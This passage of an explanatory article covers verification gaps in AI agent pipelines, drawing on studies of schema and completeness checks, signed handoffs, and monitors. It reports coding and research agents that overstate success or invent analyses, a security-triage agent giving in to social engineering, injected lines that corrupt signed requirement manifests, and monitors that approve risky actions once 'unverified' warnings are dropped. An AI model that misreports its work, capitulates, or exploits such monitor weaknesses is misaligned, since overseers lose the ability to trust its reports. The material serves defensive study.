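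Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) now requires security vendors in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the effects. It also announced a private preview of Windows features that let security products run outside the kernel, which should make failures less damaging and recovery easier.

### What outsiders have established

Most of the detail about the validator comes from CrowdStrike. Microsoft examined crash reports and confirmed that CrowdStrike's driver had read memory outside its bounds. It also found that the machine had opened Channel File 291, which carried the new instances, but it did not trace how the file led to the bad read. In TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, a CrowdStrike competitor, doubted that CrowdStrike was being fully transparent. Childs cited its general habit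 of secrecy and did not identify an error in its analysis.

Two court rulings have touched on CrowdStrike's testing without deciding whether it was adequate. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that a Georgia judge allowed Delta Air Lines to pursue a claim of gross negligence in May 2025. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. The judge did not rule on whether this is true, because the decision applied the "indulgent standards" of a motion to dismiss, as quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. CrowdStrike's own analysis makes the allegation plausible, at least for a Windows computer with the right version of the sensor.

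In January 2026 a federal judge in Texas dismissed a shareholder suit alleging that CrowdStrike had "no test plans and no quality assurance team". According to Insurance Journal (2026), the judge ruled that the shareholders had not plausibly alleged that a large number of the company's statements were materially false or intended to defraud. A company with poor testing could still win on that point.

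### The same gap in an agent pipeline

The refund shop's schema check also tests a draft against a description of the payment tool. Suppose the schema has an optional field for returning part of a refund to a gift card, but the tool ignores the field and sends everything to the customer's bank card. For months nobody pays with a gift card, so the field stays empty and thousands of refunds go through correctly. Then a customer returns an $80 item bought with a $50 gift card and $30 from a bank card. The agent fills in the field correctly and the schema check passes, but the tool sends all $80 to the bank card.

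The thousands of successful refunds didn't reveal the problem because none of them used the field. The shop would learn more by counting, for each field, the refunds that put a real value in it and reached the right account. Where the count is zero, the shop can run a refund through the payment tool's test mode before letting agents use the field. It should repeat the test when the tool changes. If an update makes the tool read amounts in cents, an old schema check will still pass drafts in dollars, and a $60 refund will become 60 cents.

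Agents may run into these gaps sooner than ordinary software because a language model may use any field in the tool's description, while a hand-written program tends to fill in the same few fields every time. The payment tool should therefore reject any request that contains a field it can't handle, so that a mismatch with the schema stops the payment.

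## Completeness and signature checks that accept wrong decisions

A schema check will accept a well-formed refund that the shop doesn't owe, and current language models rarely make the structural errors it can catch. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that nearly all models can extract data into valid JSON, but the best score for correct values was 83.0% for text sources and 23.7% for audio. In *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of order-taking agents, the small model Gemma-2-2B matched the schema every time when the software enforced it, but got the meaning right in 2.0% of cases.

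Developers often respond with stricter checks on form. They may require an agent to discuss every piece of evidence, or each message between agents to carry a valid signature. Two experiments from 2026 tested such checks on decisions known to be bad.

### A security gate that passed every change of verdict

Some security teams use agents to sort alerts about possible attacks. In the design described in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a verdict of "false positive" closes the alert, perhaps with no further human review. An attacker therefore gains if someone can persuade the agent to dismiss a correct alert. But the agent must also be able to change its verdict when new evidence justifies it, for example when a new log shows that a suspicious login was a scheduled test.

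*Evaluation Theater*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, simulated a security pipeline with eight leading models. A gate checked whether the agent had addressed all the evidence. In 144 trials a model changed its verdict legitimately, and in 49 it gave in to social engineering (pressure or manipulation). The gate gave all 193 trials a perfect completeness score and blocked none of them.

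The paper's mirror-pair diagnostic compares two groups of verdict changes that look alike in form, one with good reasons and the other with bad reasons. The gate passed 100% of both groups, so its Youden's *J* was 0.

The gate passed all 49 bad changes, which a much better gate would be unlikely to do by chance. If the true false-pass rate is *f*, the chance of 49 passes in a row is *f*⁴⁹, which is 0.6% at a rate of 90% and reaches 5% at 94.1%. The false-pass rate is therefore above about 94% with 95% confidence. This assumes independent trials, which is doubtful when eight models work through one simulated pipeline. If the 49 trials were equivalent to only ten independent ones, the lower bound would drop to 74%, which is still a very poor rate.

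The gate might block an agent that skipped a log file, and a developer could test this by deleting the discussion of one item from a finished report. But when these models changed their verdicts, they wrote something about every item and still reached a bad conclusion.

In some trials the models recorded suspicion in their structured output but still changed the verdict, a pattern the paper calls "recognize-but-capitulate". A completeness gate would not catch this, because a field that contains "this request looks suspicious" counts as complete. A simple rule could catch it by sending a case to a person whenever the agent records a suspicion and then closes the alert.

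### Scoring the content instead

*Evaluation Theater* proposes a Cognitive Compliance Index based on content signals that the completeness gate does not check. The index's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is 0.934, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.899 to 0.966. AUROC is the probability that the index ranks a randomly chosen legitimate change and a randomly chosen capitulation in the right order, with ties counted as half. The completeness gate ties on all 7,056 possible pairs, so its AUROC is 0.5, equivalent to chance.

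The error rates of a gate built on the index would depend on the chosen cutoff, so an AUROC of 0.934 doesn't mean the gate would be right 93.4% of the time. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that blocked 90% of capitulations would also block about 20% of legitimate changes. The reported results come from the paper's abstract, which doesn't name the signals. Like Bhardwaj and colleagues' repaired gates, any such index needs to be tested on cases that weren't used to design it.

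In credit checks, too, a decision can have complete records and still be unsound. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) ran a pipeline on a benchmark of 23,000 cases, of which 3,582 were undecidable because necessary sources had not responded. The pipeline should have escalated these cases but decided 55.1% of them. Its records of where evidence came from were complete in 93.4% of all cases. Even if every incomplete record belonged to one of these unsupported decisions, about 450 of the roughly 1,970 would still have had complete records. A version with a judge and a recovery step decided 6.5% of the undecidable cases.

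Requiring a complete answer can also make the content worse. Kumar (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, tested 11 models and found that an instruction to always answer led eight to invent answers to questions they would otherwise have treated as unanswerable. A form should therefore have a valid way to record "unknown". The alert-sorting design above does this by requiring the agent to leave the verdict field empty while it is still gathering evidence.

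### Signed requirements in a chain of agents

An agent may also decide badly because another agent passed on the wrong instructions. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Signed but Not Safe*, using invented office requests simple enough for a program to score exactly. In one request, granting administrator rights required a security review, and a review ruled out remote access for a vendor. The request also listed preferences that conflicted with these rules, so an agent that was missing a rule was likely to break it.

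Only one agent, the orchestrator, read the request. It wrote the requirements in a handoff message to two workers and a merger. The workers proposed values for their own settings, and the merger combined them into a final decision.

In the signed version, the orchestrator copied each requirement word for word and added a predicate, a condition that a program can test. Ordinary code then did the following:

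1. It removed any requirement whose quotation did not appear in the request.
2. It signed the remaining list, called a manifest.
3. It checked the signature when the manifest arrived, and stopped if the check failed.
4. It tested the merger's decision against every predicate.

The last step was a deterministic verifier, a program that always returns the same verdict for the same input. If the decision failed this check, the merger had one chance to repair it before the system refused to act.

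The table shows the share of runs in which the small model Qwen3-8B committed a decision that broke a requirement. Each figure is based on 48 runs.

| Handoff and check | No attack | Requirement altered in transit | False notice in a tool's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON list, no check | 56.2% | 91.7% | 64.6% |
| JSON list, model checker | 18.8% | 52.1% | 16.7% |
| Unsigned manifest, verifier | 14.6% | 79.2% | 14.6% |
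| Signed manifest, verifier | 14.6% | 0% | 14.6% |
| Signed manifest built from the true requirements, verifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The signature made a difference only when someone altered a requirement in transit. Without the signature, the verifier tested the decision against the forged requirement. In the other two columns, the signed and unsigned manifests did equally well, so the improvement over plain JSON came from checking the decision.

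Chen and colleagues' main result is a fall from 69.4% with the unchecked JSON list to 9.0% with the signed manifest, across three attacks. (The third attack presented a requirement to the merger as only advisory.) The unsigned manifest averages 35.4% across the same attacks. By subtraction, the verifier accounts for about 34 points of the fall and the signature for about 26.

Most of the signed system's safety came from refusing to act. With no attack, it refused 39.6% of requests and completed 43.8% correctly, the same share as plain JSON. When someone altered a requirement, it refused nearly every request and completed none correctly. This is probably a good tradeoff for a payment that a person can review later.

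Chen and colleagues also gave a model checker the same information as the verifier and recorded its verdicts without acting on them. Of 61 bad first decisions, the verifier caught 48 (78.7%) and the model checker caught 36 (59.0%). On 28 good decisions, the verifier raised 12 fewer false alarms than the model checker. The model checker used a single fixed prompt. A better prompt or model might improve its results, though model judges have other weaknesses.

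The advantage over plain JSON also depended on the agents being unreliable. With no attack, gpt-oss-20b broke a requirement in only 2.8% of runs with plain JSON and 11.1% with a signed manifest. For gemma-4-12b, the figures were 8.3% and 16.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra errors in gpt-oss-20b to the verifier enforcing requirements that the orchestrator had extracted wrongly. They did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

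### What a signature establishes

A digital signature is a code computed from a message and a secret key. Someone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that it hasn't been altered since. Chen and colleagues changed a single byte in a signed manifest 900 times, and verification failed every time. It also failed for all 600 signatures made with another agent's key.

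Whether a signature identifies the sender depends on how the system manages its keys. The original runs used one shared secret key for signing and checking, so a signature couldn't show which key holder had signed a message. Chen and colleagues later re-signed the stored manifests with a separate key for each orchestrator. All 832 receipt checks gave the same verdict as before.

A signature also doesn't show that a message belongs to the current job. If the refund shop signs an approval for $60, someone could attach the same valid approval to a second payment. Chen and colleagues therefore put a task identifier and a task-specific number inside the signed text. The shop would also need to record which approvals it has already used.

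A signature doesn't show that a message is right. Suppose a customer writes, "Refund the headphones only if a replacement can't arrive by Friday", and the orchestrator records and signs "Refund the headphones". The payment agent will receive an authentic, unaltered instruction to make a refund that the customer may not want. Agents can lose warnings in the same way when they summarize one another's work.

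The signed system still broke requirements in 14.6% of runs with no attack because its verifier tested decisions against the manifest, which was sometimes wrong. Of 139 items that passed the quotation check, 54 were genuine quotations from the request but expressed preferences that the orchestrator had recorded as mandatory. When Chen and colleagues supplied the true requirements instead, no decision broke any of them.

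An attacker can exploit the same gap. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues added one line to the text the orchestrator read before writing the manifest. The line withdrew a requirement, reworded it, or contained an instruction to leave it out.

| Model | Broke a requirement, no attack | Broke a requirement, added line | Harmless requests refused by a later gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 45.8% |
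| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 22.2% |

All 76 bad decisions behind the middle column came from a manifest that was already corrupt when the code signed it, so every signature was valid. The quotation check didn't catch them either, because the attacker's line was in the text the orchestrator received.

The last column concerns a gate that Chen and colleagues designed afterwards and applied to the recorded runs. It would have stopped all 76 bad decisions, and its completeness check caught every one. This check searched the original request for words such as "must" and "never", and blocked the signature if any sentence containing such a word had no valid item in the manifest covering it. The attack had removed or altered the requirement in the manifest but left the user's sentence in the request.

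The security gate in *Evaluation Theater* also checked completeness, without success. Comparing the manifest with the request can reveal a missing requirement, but it doesn't catch an agent that capitulates, because that agent omits nothing and its error is in its reasoning.

The perfect score is a best case because Chen and colleagues took the gate's word lists partly from their own attack templates. An attacker who kept the user's sentence but changed a number in its predicate would get past the gate. The refusal rates also overstate the harm to honest users. Of the 22 harmless requests refused for Qwen3-8B, seven would have led to a bad decision, 11 had already failed or stopped, and only four would have ended correctly.

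### When a check on form is enough

Checks on form take little compute, are repeatable, and catch real errors. Chen and colleagues' verifier ran in microseconds, whereas adding a model checker to the JSON handoff raised the number of tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, by about half. Errors of form matter in healthcare because a hospital system can't use a record it can't read, even if the record is accurate. In *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026), a validator checks clinical records for missing fields, wrong types, invalid codes and values out of range. It sends specific errors back to the model for up to three rounds of repair, with human review as the proposed fallback.

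Enforcing a schema sometimes improves a model's decisions as well as its formatting. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, it reduced the share of cases in which Llama-3.1-8B accepted an unsafe order from 13.3% to 8.3%, but the model still handled only 36.0% of cases correctly.

Counting malformed outputs can also expose a broken check. In Chen and colleagues' first pilot, every verdict from the model checker was unreadable because the model had wrapped its answers in an extra layer of JSON. Their software treated unreadable verdicts as approvals, so it would have approved everything. But the pilot exceeded the 10% limit on unreadable verdicts that they had set in advance. They then fixed the parser and recovered all 58 verdicts.

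A check on form is enough if the next step only needs readable data, or if another check covers the decision before it does harm. It can still be too strict. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that computes the right values but saves them as `result.csv`, when the grader looks for `results.csv`. If nobody told the agent which name to use, the failure is not evidence about its calculations.

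When an agent handles refunds or flight cancellations, its important errors are often well formed. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested an agent on simulated airline bookings and found that it made wrongful changes in 54 of 100 conversations. In 35 of them, its only error was to make extra changes, which can be well formed.

Ordinary code can catch some of these errors if it has access to the facts. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, used the same airline benchmark, whose tools carry out well-formed requests even when the airline's policy forbids them. They added four gates that looked up the booking before allowing a change. An inexpensive model's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs gave almost the same gain. A stronger model, gpt-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% in a smaller test that they didn't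 repeat.

Nearly all of the inexpensive model's gain came from the gate on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked one. Another gate was right in only 5% of its rejections. Both gates were deterministic and read the database, so a developer would have to examine what each had blocked to discover the difference.

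## Agents' reports of checks, and warnings lost between agents

In a long pipeline, the next agent or person often sees only a statement about a check, such as a coding agent's closing message that all tests pass, or a note in a shared memory that a manager approved a refund. The statement is wrong if the agent misreports the check. An accurate statement can also become wrong if a later step drops its warning that nobody has verified something.

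### How often coding agents misreport their work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' work reports with records of what the agents had done. A work report is an agent's account, at some point in a conversation, of what it has changed, tested and found. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 57 contained three or more.

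The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents in public code repositories. Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each of the 467 sessions that contained any. They left out 16 reports outside the study's scope and 16 they could not classify. One author compared the claims with the conversation and tool records up to that point, and another verified the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly claimed more than they supported. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. The label does not indicate whether an agent meant to mislead anyone.

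The rate may differ in other settings. These developers were early adopters who had all chosen to publish their session logs, and the sample includes no private company code. Yang and colleagues also left a claim unresolved when they couldn't settle it from the records, so some of the 273 apparently clean reports may contain errors.

To see what kinds of claim go wrong, they used a separate set of cases in which the agent admitted a problem after a user challenged its claim. They took these cases from the inaccurate self-reports catalogued in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions. They sorted 339 claims into four categories.

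| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | After 225 tests passed, an agent pushed its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done" |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line showing that the tool had run, and reported "All clean"; a later run found a formatting error |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent named one audio component as the cause of silence without isolating it |
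| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported its fix "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check on the previous version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to several categories. Yang and colleagues divide the categories into eleven subtypes. The largest, with 110 claims, is overstated completeness, where an agent says everything is finished but a required part is missing. Users noticed all of these errors, so the mix may be different among errors that users missed.

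In one case, a program failed because its database had no tables. The agent added calls to a routine for creating them and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent reread the routine only after this failure, and found that it discarded every SQL database command because each began with a comment. A single query after a restart would have shown that the edit had created no tables.

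Many of the other cases also include real work and checks that passed. The 225 tests did pass, for instance, but passing tests leave some questions about the code open, and they can't show that it reached the right repository.

### What false reports cost, and how well a detector finds them

Once a user had challenged a claim, resolving it took a mean of 4.29 user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were 3 messages and 5.57 minutes, so some long cases pull the means up. The recorded time covers the agent's responses and tool runs but not the user's reading and thinking. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions, though some of that was probably annoyance at broken software. These figures exclude the harm from false claims that nobody challenged, which could be much greater.

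Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the preceding records. On 2,356 labelled claims, FaithDetector achieved a macro-F1 of 93.06%. Simply asking the same model to find unfaithful claims in the report achieved 80.42%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of errors caught). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims.

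The published rates imply the counts below, which are easier to use when choosing a check. In these counts, no alarm means a pass.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| False-pass rate | 13.0% | 40.3% |
| Youden's *J* | 0.85 | 0.56 |

These are good results for a model judge, but a report usually contains several claims. If the errors were independent, an accurate report with six claims, about the average here, would have a 13% chance of at least one false alarm. A pipeline that blocked every flagged report would therefore block accurate ones fairly often. In one false alarm, an agent claimed that an installation had generated a certain file. The file had been absent before and the installation succeeded, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for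 the file afterwards. Yang and colleagues recommend using the detector to support human review. They also acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector, which would inflate its scores.

### False completion claims in agent-building and research

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, used a narrower measure and found a lower rate. They had coding agents build or improve other agents to written requirements, then compared the final reports with the coding agents' own records. The records contradicted a claim of completion in 6 of 42 reports on agents built from scratch and in 3 of 19 reports on attempts to improve an existing agent, or 15% overall. The records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure. An agent's admission of failure therefore seems more trustworthy than its claim of success, though the numbers are small.

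In a third group of tasks, the builders added features to existing agent software, and 33 runs delivered a product. In 13 of them, the product reported outcomes that its own logs or data contradicted. One product, meant to document the effects of code changes, passed every validity gate and marked its run complete, but four of its five required output categories were empty in every test case. A builder's error can thus cause the software to keep producing false reports after the builder has finished.

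False completion claims are not inevitable. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 coding-agent configurations on small repositories, each with a shortcut that made the work look finished. In 12 runs each, most configurations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done, and the worst did so twice. The true rate for a configuration that scored zero in 12 could still be as high as 22%. Agents also probably overclaim less on a small task with one clear right answer than on a long one where "done" is a matter of judgment.

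Agents can invent more in research reports, because a reader may have no product to try. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 research tasks. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared two texts on heredity and environment. It reported a robustness check in which it had catalogued 30 environmental annotations in one text and 14 hereditarian assertions in the other. The code contained no such catalogue, only 10 features for one side and 11 for the other, and the agent had assigned the scores itself. The agent also claimed to have coded both texts in full, although its downloads had been cut short.

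A model grader gave this report 1.0 on every dimension. It did not compare the report with the code, so it could not tell a real cross-validation from one the agent made up. If anything, an invented robustness check makes a report look more careful.

Fei and colleagues detected the invented claims with a different judge, an agent that could open the code, logs and data files and run programs. It flagged 60.5% of the 800 runs for including a claim in the report that couldn't be traced to the code or logs. The exact rate is uncertain because Fei and colleagues don't give the judge's accuracy for each type of failure. On 50 runs labelled by experts, the judge found 80.7% of the failures, compared with 63.5% for a model that saw only the transcript. The judge also had a more detailed rubric, so file access may not explain the whole difference.

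### What happens when "unverified" disappears

An honest warning helps only if it reaches whoever makes the decision. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested what happens when it doesn't. In the experiment, a monitor model read a proposed action with a note from earlier agents and answered APPROVE or REFUSE. Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be acceptable only with verified authorization. One was to issue a $480 refund to a customer described in a support ticket.

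Each action appeared in four conditions that differed only in the note. The table gives approval rates for two of the monitors, measured as the average probability that the model assigned to APPROVE.

| Condition | Note about authorization | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | None | 24.3% | 75.1% |
| Marker visible | "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized" | 5.2% | 8.9% |
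| Marker lost | "this action is authorized" | 60.1% | 97.5% |
| Explicitly verified | "VERIFIED: this action is authorized" | 60.9% | 97.8% |

Hu defines the status-loss effect as the approval rate with the marker lost minus the rate with it visible. The effect is 55 percentage points for Llama and 89 for Qwen. The last two rows are just as worrying, because the monitors treated a bare assertion almost exactly like a verified one. Youden's *J* for distinguishing verified authorization from merely asserted authorization is 0.56 for Llama and 0.89 for Qwen when the marker is visible, but drops to about 0.01 and 0.00 when the marker is lost.

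Removing the marker also removed the words that attributed the claim to the planner, so Hu tried other wordings to find out which part mattered. In the same test, Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the risky actions when the claim was marked "requester-reported" and 16% when it was marked "UNVERIFIED". For this model, saying who made the claim prevented far fewer risky approvals than saying that nobody had checked it.

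Some monitors showed little caution toward claims even when they were marked unverified. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the actions when given no claim and 99% when given a claim marked unverified. A developer who tested only whether the marker survived the pipeline would miss this problem.

Nine of the 11 models were small, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and none was a frontier model. The two larger commercial services also showed the effect, with approval rising from 6% to 98.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 48% to 99.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Hu used the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to label outputs but did not test them as monitors, so the size of the effect in the best current models is unknown. The effect also depends on which actions are tested. Hu picked the 40 actions because the right decision depended on authorization. On unsafe tool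 calls from ATBench, an existing benchmark, removing the marker raised average approval only from 62.9% to 73.5%.

### Ordinary summaries and memories lose warnings

A warning can be lost without an attacker removing it, because agents constantly shorten text for one another and a warning is easy to cut. Hu asked five models to summarize notes containing a claim marked as unverified, and five to compress such notes for an agent's memory. The summaries lost the warning's meaning in 10–13% of cases, mostly because of the smallest model. The memory notes lost it in 36–90% of cases, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B lost none of the warnings in its 12 summaries but 90% of those in its 50 memory notes, so a model that does well at one kind of shortening may do badly at another.

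Hu then joined the steps into a pipeline, with a small summarizer, a memory compressor and a monitor. The pipeline also handled 16 safe requests that a monitor should approve, such as adding a new employee to a shared calendar. The *J* column below shows how well each monitor separated safe requests from risky ones.

| Monitor | Risky actions approved, marker intact → after pipeline | Safe requests approved, marker intact → after pipeline | *J*, marker intact → after pipeline |
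|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% → 81% | 43% → 100% | 0.38 → 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% → 67% | 53% → 100% | 0.49 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% → 57% | 0% → 100% | 0 → 0.43 |

After the pipeline had shortened the notes, the monitors approved 57–81% of the risky actions. With the marker intact, Qwen2.5-14B refused every request, including the safe ones, and the other two monitors refused about half of the safe requests. The marker mainly made the monitors more cautious overall, so losing it made them more permissive with safe and risky requests alike. It did not make them better at telling the two apart, since *J* averaged over the three monitors was 0.29 with the marker and 0.32 without it.

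The results also suggest that a false credential is only part of the problem. In the earlier test, Qwen2.5-14B approved 75.1% of the risky actions when the note contained no claim, more than the 57% it approved after the pipeline. Hu also examined 15 notes per monitor in which the warning had not survived, and 11 of them had also lost the claim of authorization. In such cases the monitor may simply be approving requests by default, since the note contains neither a warning nor a claim of authorization.

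### Repairs in the text fall short

Hu tried several ways to restore the warning by changing the text, and none worked reliably.

- **Putting the tag back.** Adding "UNVERIFIED" to the end of the notes that had lost it reduced risky approvals by 15–27 percentage points. They still ranged from 41% to 69%. Placing the tag next to the claim worked better, but only four notes per monitor still had a claim to put it next to.
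- **Using a better summarizer.** With Llama-3.1-8B as the summarizer, the warning's wording survived in 98% of notes instead of 59%. The two monitors in this test still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summaries often stated the authorization first and left the caveat for the end, where it no longer clearly applied to the claim.
- **Instructing the monitor.** Hu told the monitors to count an action as authorized only if someone had verified the authorization. This eliminated the status-loss effect for two Qwen models but increased it for a smaller one. Llama-3.1-8B began to refuse many legitimate requests.

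A developer might find a combination of repairs that works for one set of models. They would need to test it again whenever any of the models changed, because each repair depends on how a particular model reads or rewrites prose.

### Whether passing a claim through a tool verifies it

A pipeline can also make a claim look verified even when it passes on the full text. Suppose the refund agent has a tool called `policy_expert`, which is another language model with a prompt about refunds. The tool answers "This refund is within policy" without looking anything up, and the pipeline files the answer as a tool result, next to the order record from the shop's database. A later agent may trust the answer as much as the record.

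In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that common agent frameworks invite this mistake. They hold that a claim has warrant if accepted inference rules connect it to observations, and that a step adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a new validated rule. Semantic laundering occurs when a weakly supported claim crosses a trusted boundary, such as a tool call, and the system then treats it as well supported even though no step has added warrant.

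Their main result is a theorem with three assumptions about a system:

1. It treats statements from agents and from tools as interchangeable.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. It lets statements from language models influence whether a claim counts as established.

Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that circular justification is then inevitable. In their proof, an agent makes a claim and sends it to a tool that contains another language model. The system records the tool's answer as an observation and uses it to judge the original claim, even though no outside evidence has been added.

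The proof shows only that this can happen. A refund agent whose only tools are database queries can satisfy all three assumptions without interacting with a second model. Romanchuk and Bondar write that the second assumption is a problem only when the system allows tools that generate statements. They describe their result as architectural, not empirical, so it gives no estimate of how often laundering causes harm.

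They also argue that a stronger second model can't solve the problem, because even an ideal language model produces statements, not observations. This overlooks that a second model reading the same policy may notice an exception the first one missed. Its pass is then some evidence that the refund is right, though weaker evidence if both models tend to make the same mistakes. Calling the second model's answer a tool result doesn't by itself justify extra trust.

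To prevent laundering, Romanchuk and Bondar propose sorting tools into three classes. Observers, such as database queries and sensors, report the state of the world. Computations, such as sorting, transform existing observations. Generators, such as language models, produce new statements, which the system should never record as observations.

This is a sensible default and easy to add, but the class of a tool is only a rough guide to the value of its output. Fei and colleagues' judge is a generator, yet it exposed the invented cross-validation by opening files that count as new observations under Romanchuk and Bondar's definition. The agent that reported its fix "deployed and healthy" relied on a health check, which is an observer, but the check had observed the previous version. It would be safer to record what each result is based on as well as what kind of tool produced it.

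### Running the check again outside the agent

The most direct remedy is to run the check again instead of relying on the agent's report. A build pipeline can take a fresh copy of the exact version that the agent delivered and test it on a machine that the agent can't change. The result then depends on the test program's exit code, so an invented test run has no effect. For the missing database tables, the pipeline would start the server and query for them.

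The pipeline also has to confirm that it is testing the version it is about to release. Every saved version in a code repository has an identifier, so a health check can return the running version's identifier along with its result. If that identifier doesn't match the version with the fix, a passing result applies to a different version.

A second run misses the same errors as the first, and it takes time and computing power. Some actions also can't be repeated. The shop can't pay a refund again to see whether the first payment worked, but it can ask the payment provider how much it paid and to whom.

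### Tying claims to execution records

Where a second run is impractical, a pipeline can compare the agent's claims with a log that the agent didn't write. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes that the runtime, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls, write a receipt for each call and sign it so that later changes are detectable. The receipt lists the tool, the time, the number of results and facts such as names, prices and dates, which ordinary code extracts from the output. The pipeline can then detect when the agent reports five search results but the receipt lists three, or when the agent cites a call that never happened and therefore has no receipt.

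*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, in which each claim about a run must point to a logged event, a value in a file or a recorded execution. Ordinary code rejects claims without a usable pointer and can then check whether the agent called a tool, which arguments it used, and whether a required action is missing. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate faithfulness checker.

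A pointer can be valid but support a different claim from the one it is attached to. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes binding four things together: the claim's exact position in the agent's output, the source passage, the steps that led to the claim, and the version of the source that the agent saw. A real citation from last week's run then can't support a claim made today. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) makes missing records visible by fixing in advance which records should exist, and it withholds a conclusion when the evidence is insufficient. On 1,392 historical records from agent evaluations, the method reproduced the results of a manual audit.

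Receipts work best for catching false statements about what the agent did or saw. Yang and colleagues found far fewer errors of that kind than overstated successes. The agent that repaired the database would have had genuine receipts for all of its edits, and they would not have contradicted its report, because its mistake was in what it concluded from the edits. To catch such a mistake, a pipeline would still need a new test or a judge such as FaithDetector.

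Agents could make these gaps easier to see by writing better reports. Yang and colleagues suggest that whenever an agent claims success, it should state which version the claim covers, how the check was run, what record supports the claim and what remains unverified. In their example, an agent tested a plugin against a mock client, a simple stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung at the next attempt. A faithful report would have given the test result and said that startup in the real program was still unchecked. Yang and colleagues have not tested whether such reports lead people to better decisions.

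### Carrying verification status as data

Hu recommends storing a claim's verification status as structured data attached to that claim, and having the monitor read it directly. For the refund shop, the record might look like this:

```json
{
  "claim": "refund_authorized",
  "order_id": "48210077",
  "amount": 60,
  "status": "unverified",
  "asserted_by": "refund_agent",
  "verified_by": null
}
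```

The payment gate can then be a few lines of ordinary code that hold the refund unless the status is "verified" and the order number and amount match the payment. The code also holds the refund if the record is missing or unreadable, so the gate no longer depends on a warning being present. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) uses a similar format for tool results. When a result fails a check, the software passes on the original result in one field and a receipt describing the failure in another.

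A structured format does not reliably protect a status record that passes through a language model. Hu sent the same status through two summarizers, as prose and as a JSON field. Llama-3.1-8B preserved the prose every time but the JSON field in only 10% of cases. Qwen2.5-7B preserved the prose in only 20–25% of cases but the field in 85–88%. The summarizer should therefore receive only the prose, while ordinary code copies the status record unchanged from step to step. Hu did not build or test a complete system that works this way.

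Only the system in which a manager approves refunds should be able to set the status to "verified". If the refund agent can also set it, the gate again depends on the agent's own account. When the agent changes the amount or the order number, the code should reset the status to "unverified". Otherwise, an approval for $60 could be applied to a payment of $600.

Even a correct status field is evidence only for the claim it belongs to. In a test reported in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), all 122 verdict labels were correct, but 16 of the responses misreported facts and 11 others exceeded the agent's permissions. A pipeline that uses those facts later has to check them separately.

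## Test suites that accept wrong code

Rerunning an agent's tests exposes a fabricated test run, but not errors the tests can't detect. The best evidence on how often tests miss errors comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair real software and hidden tests determine whether the repairs succeed.

### How SWE-bench accepts a patch

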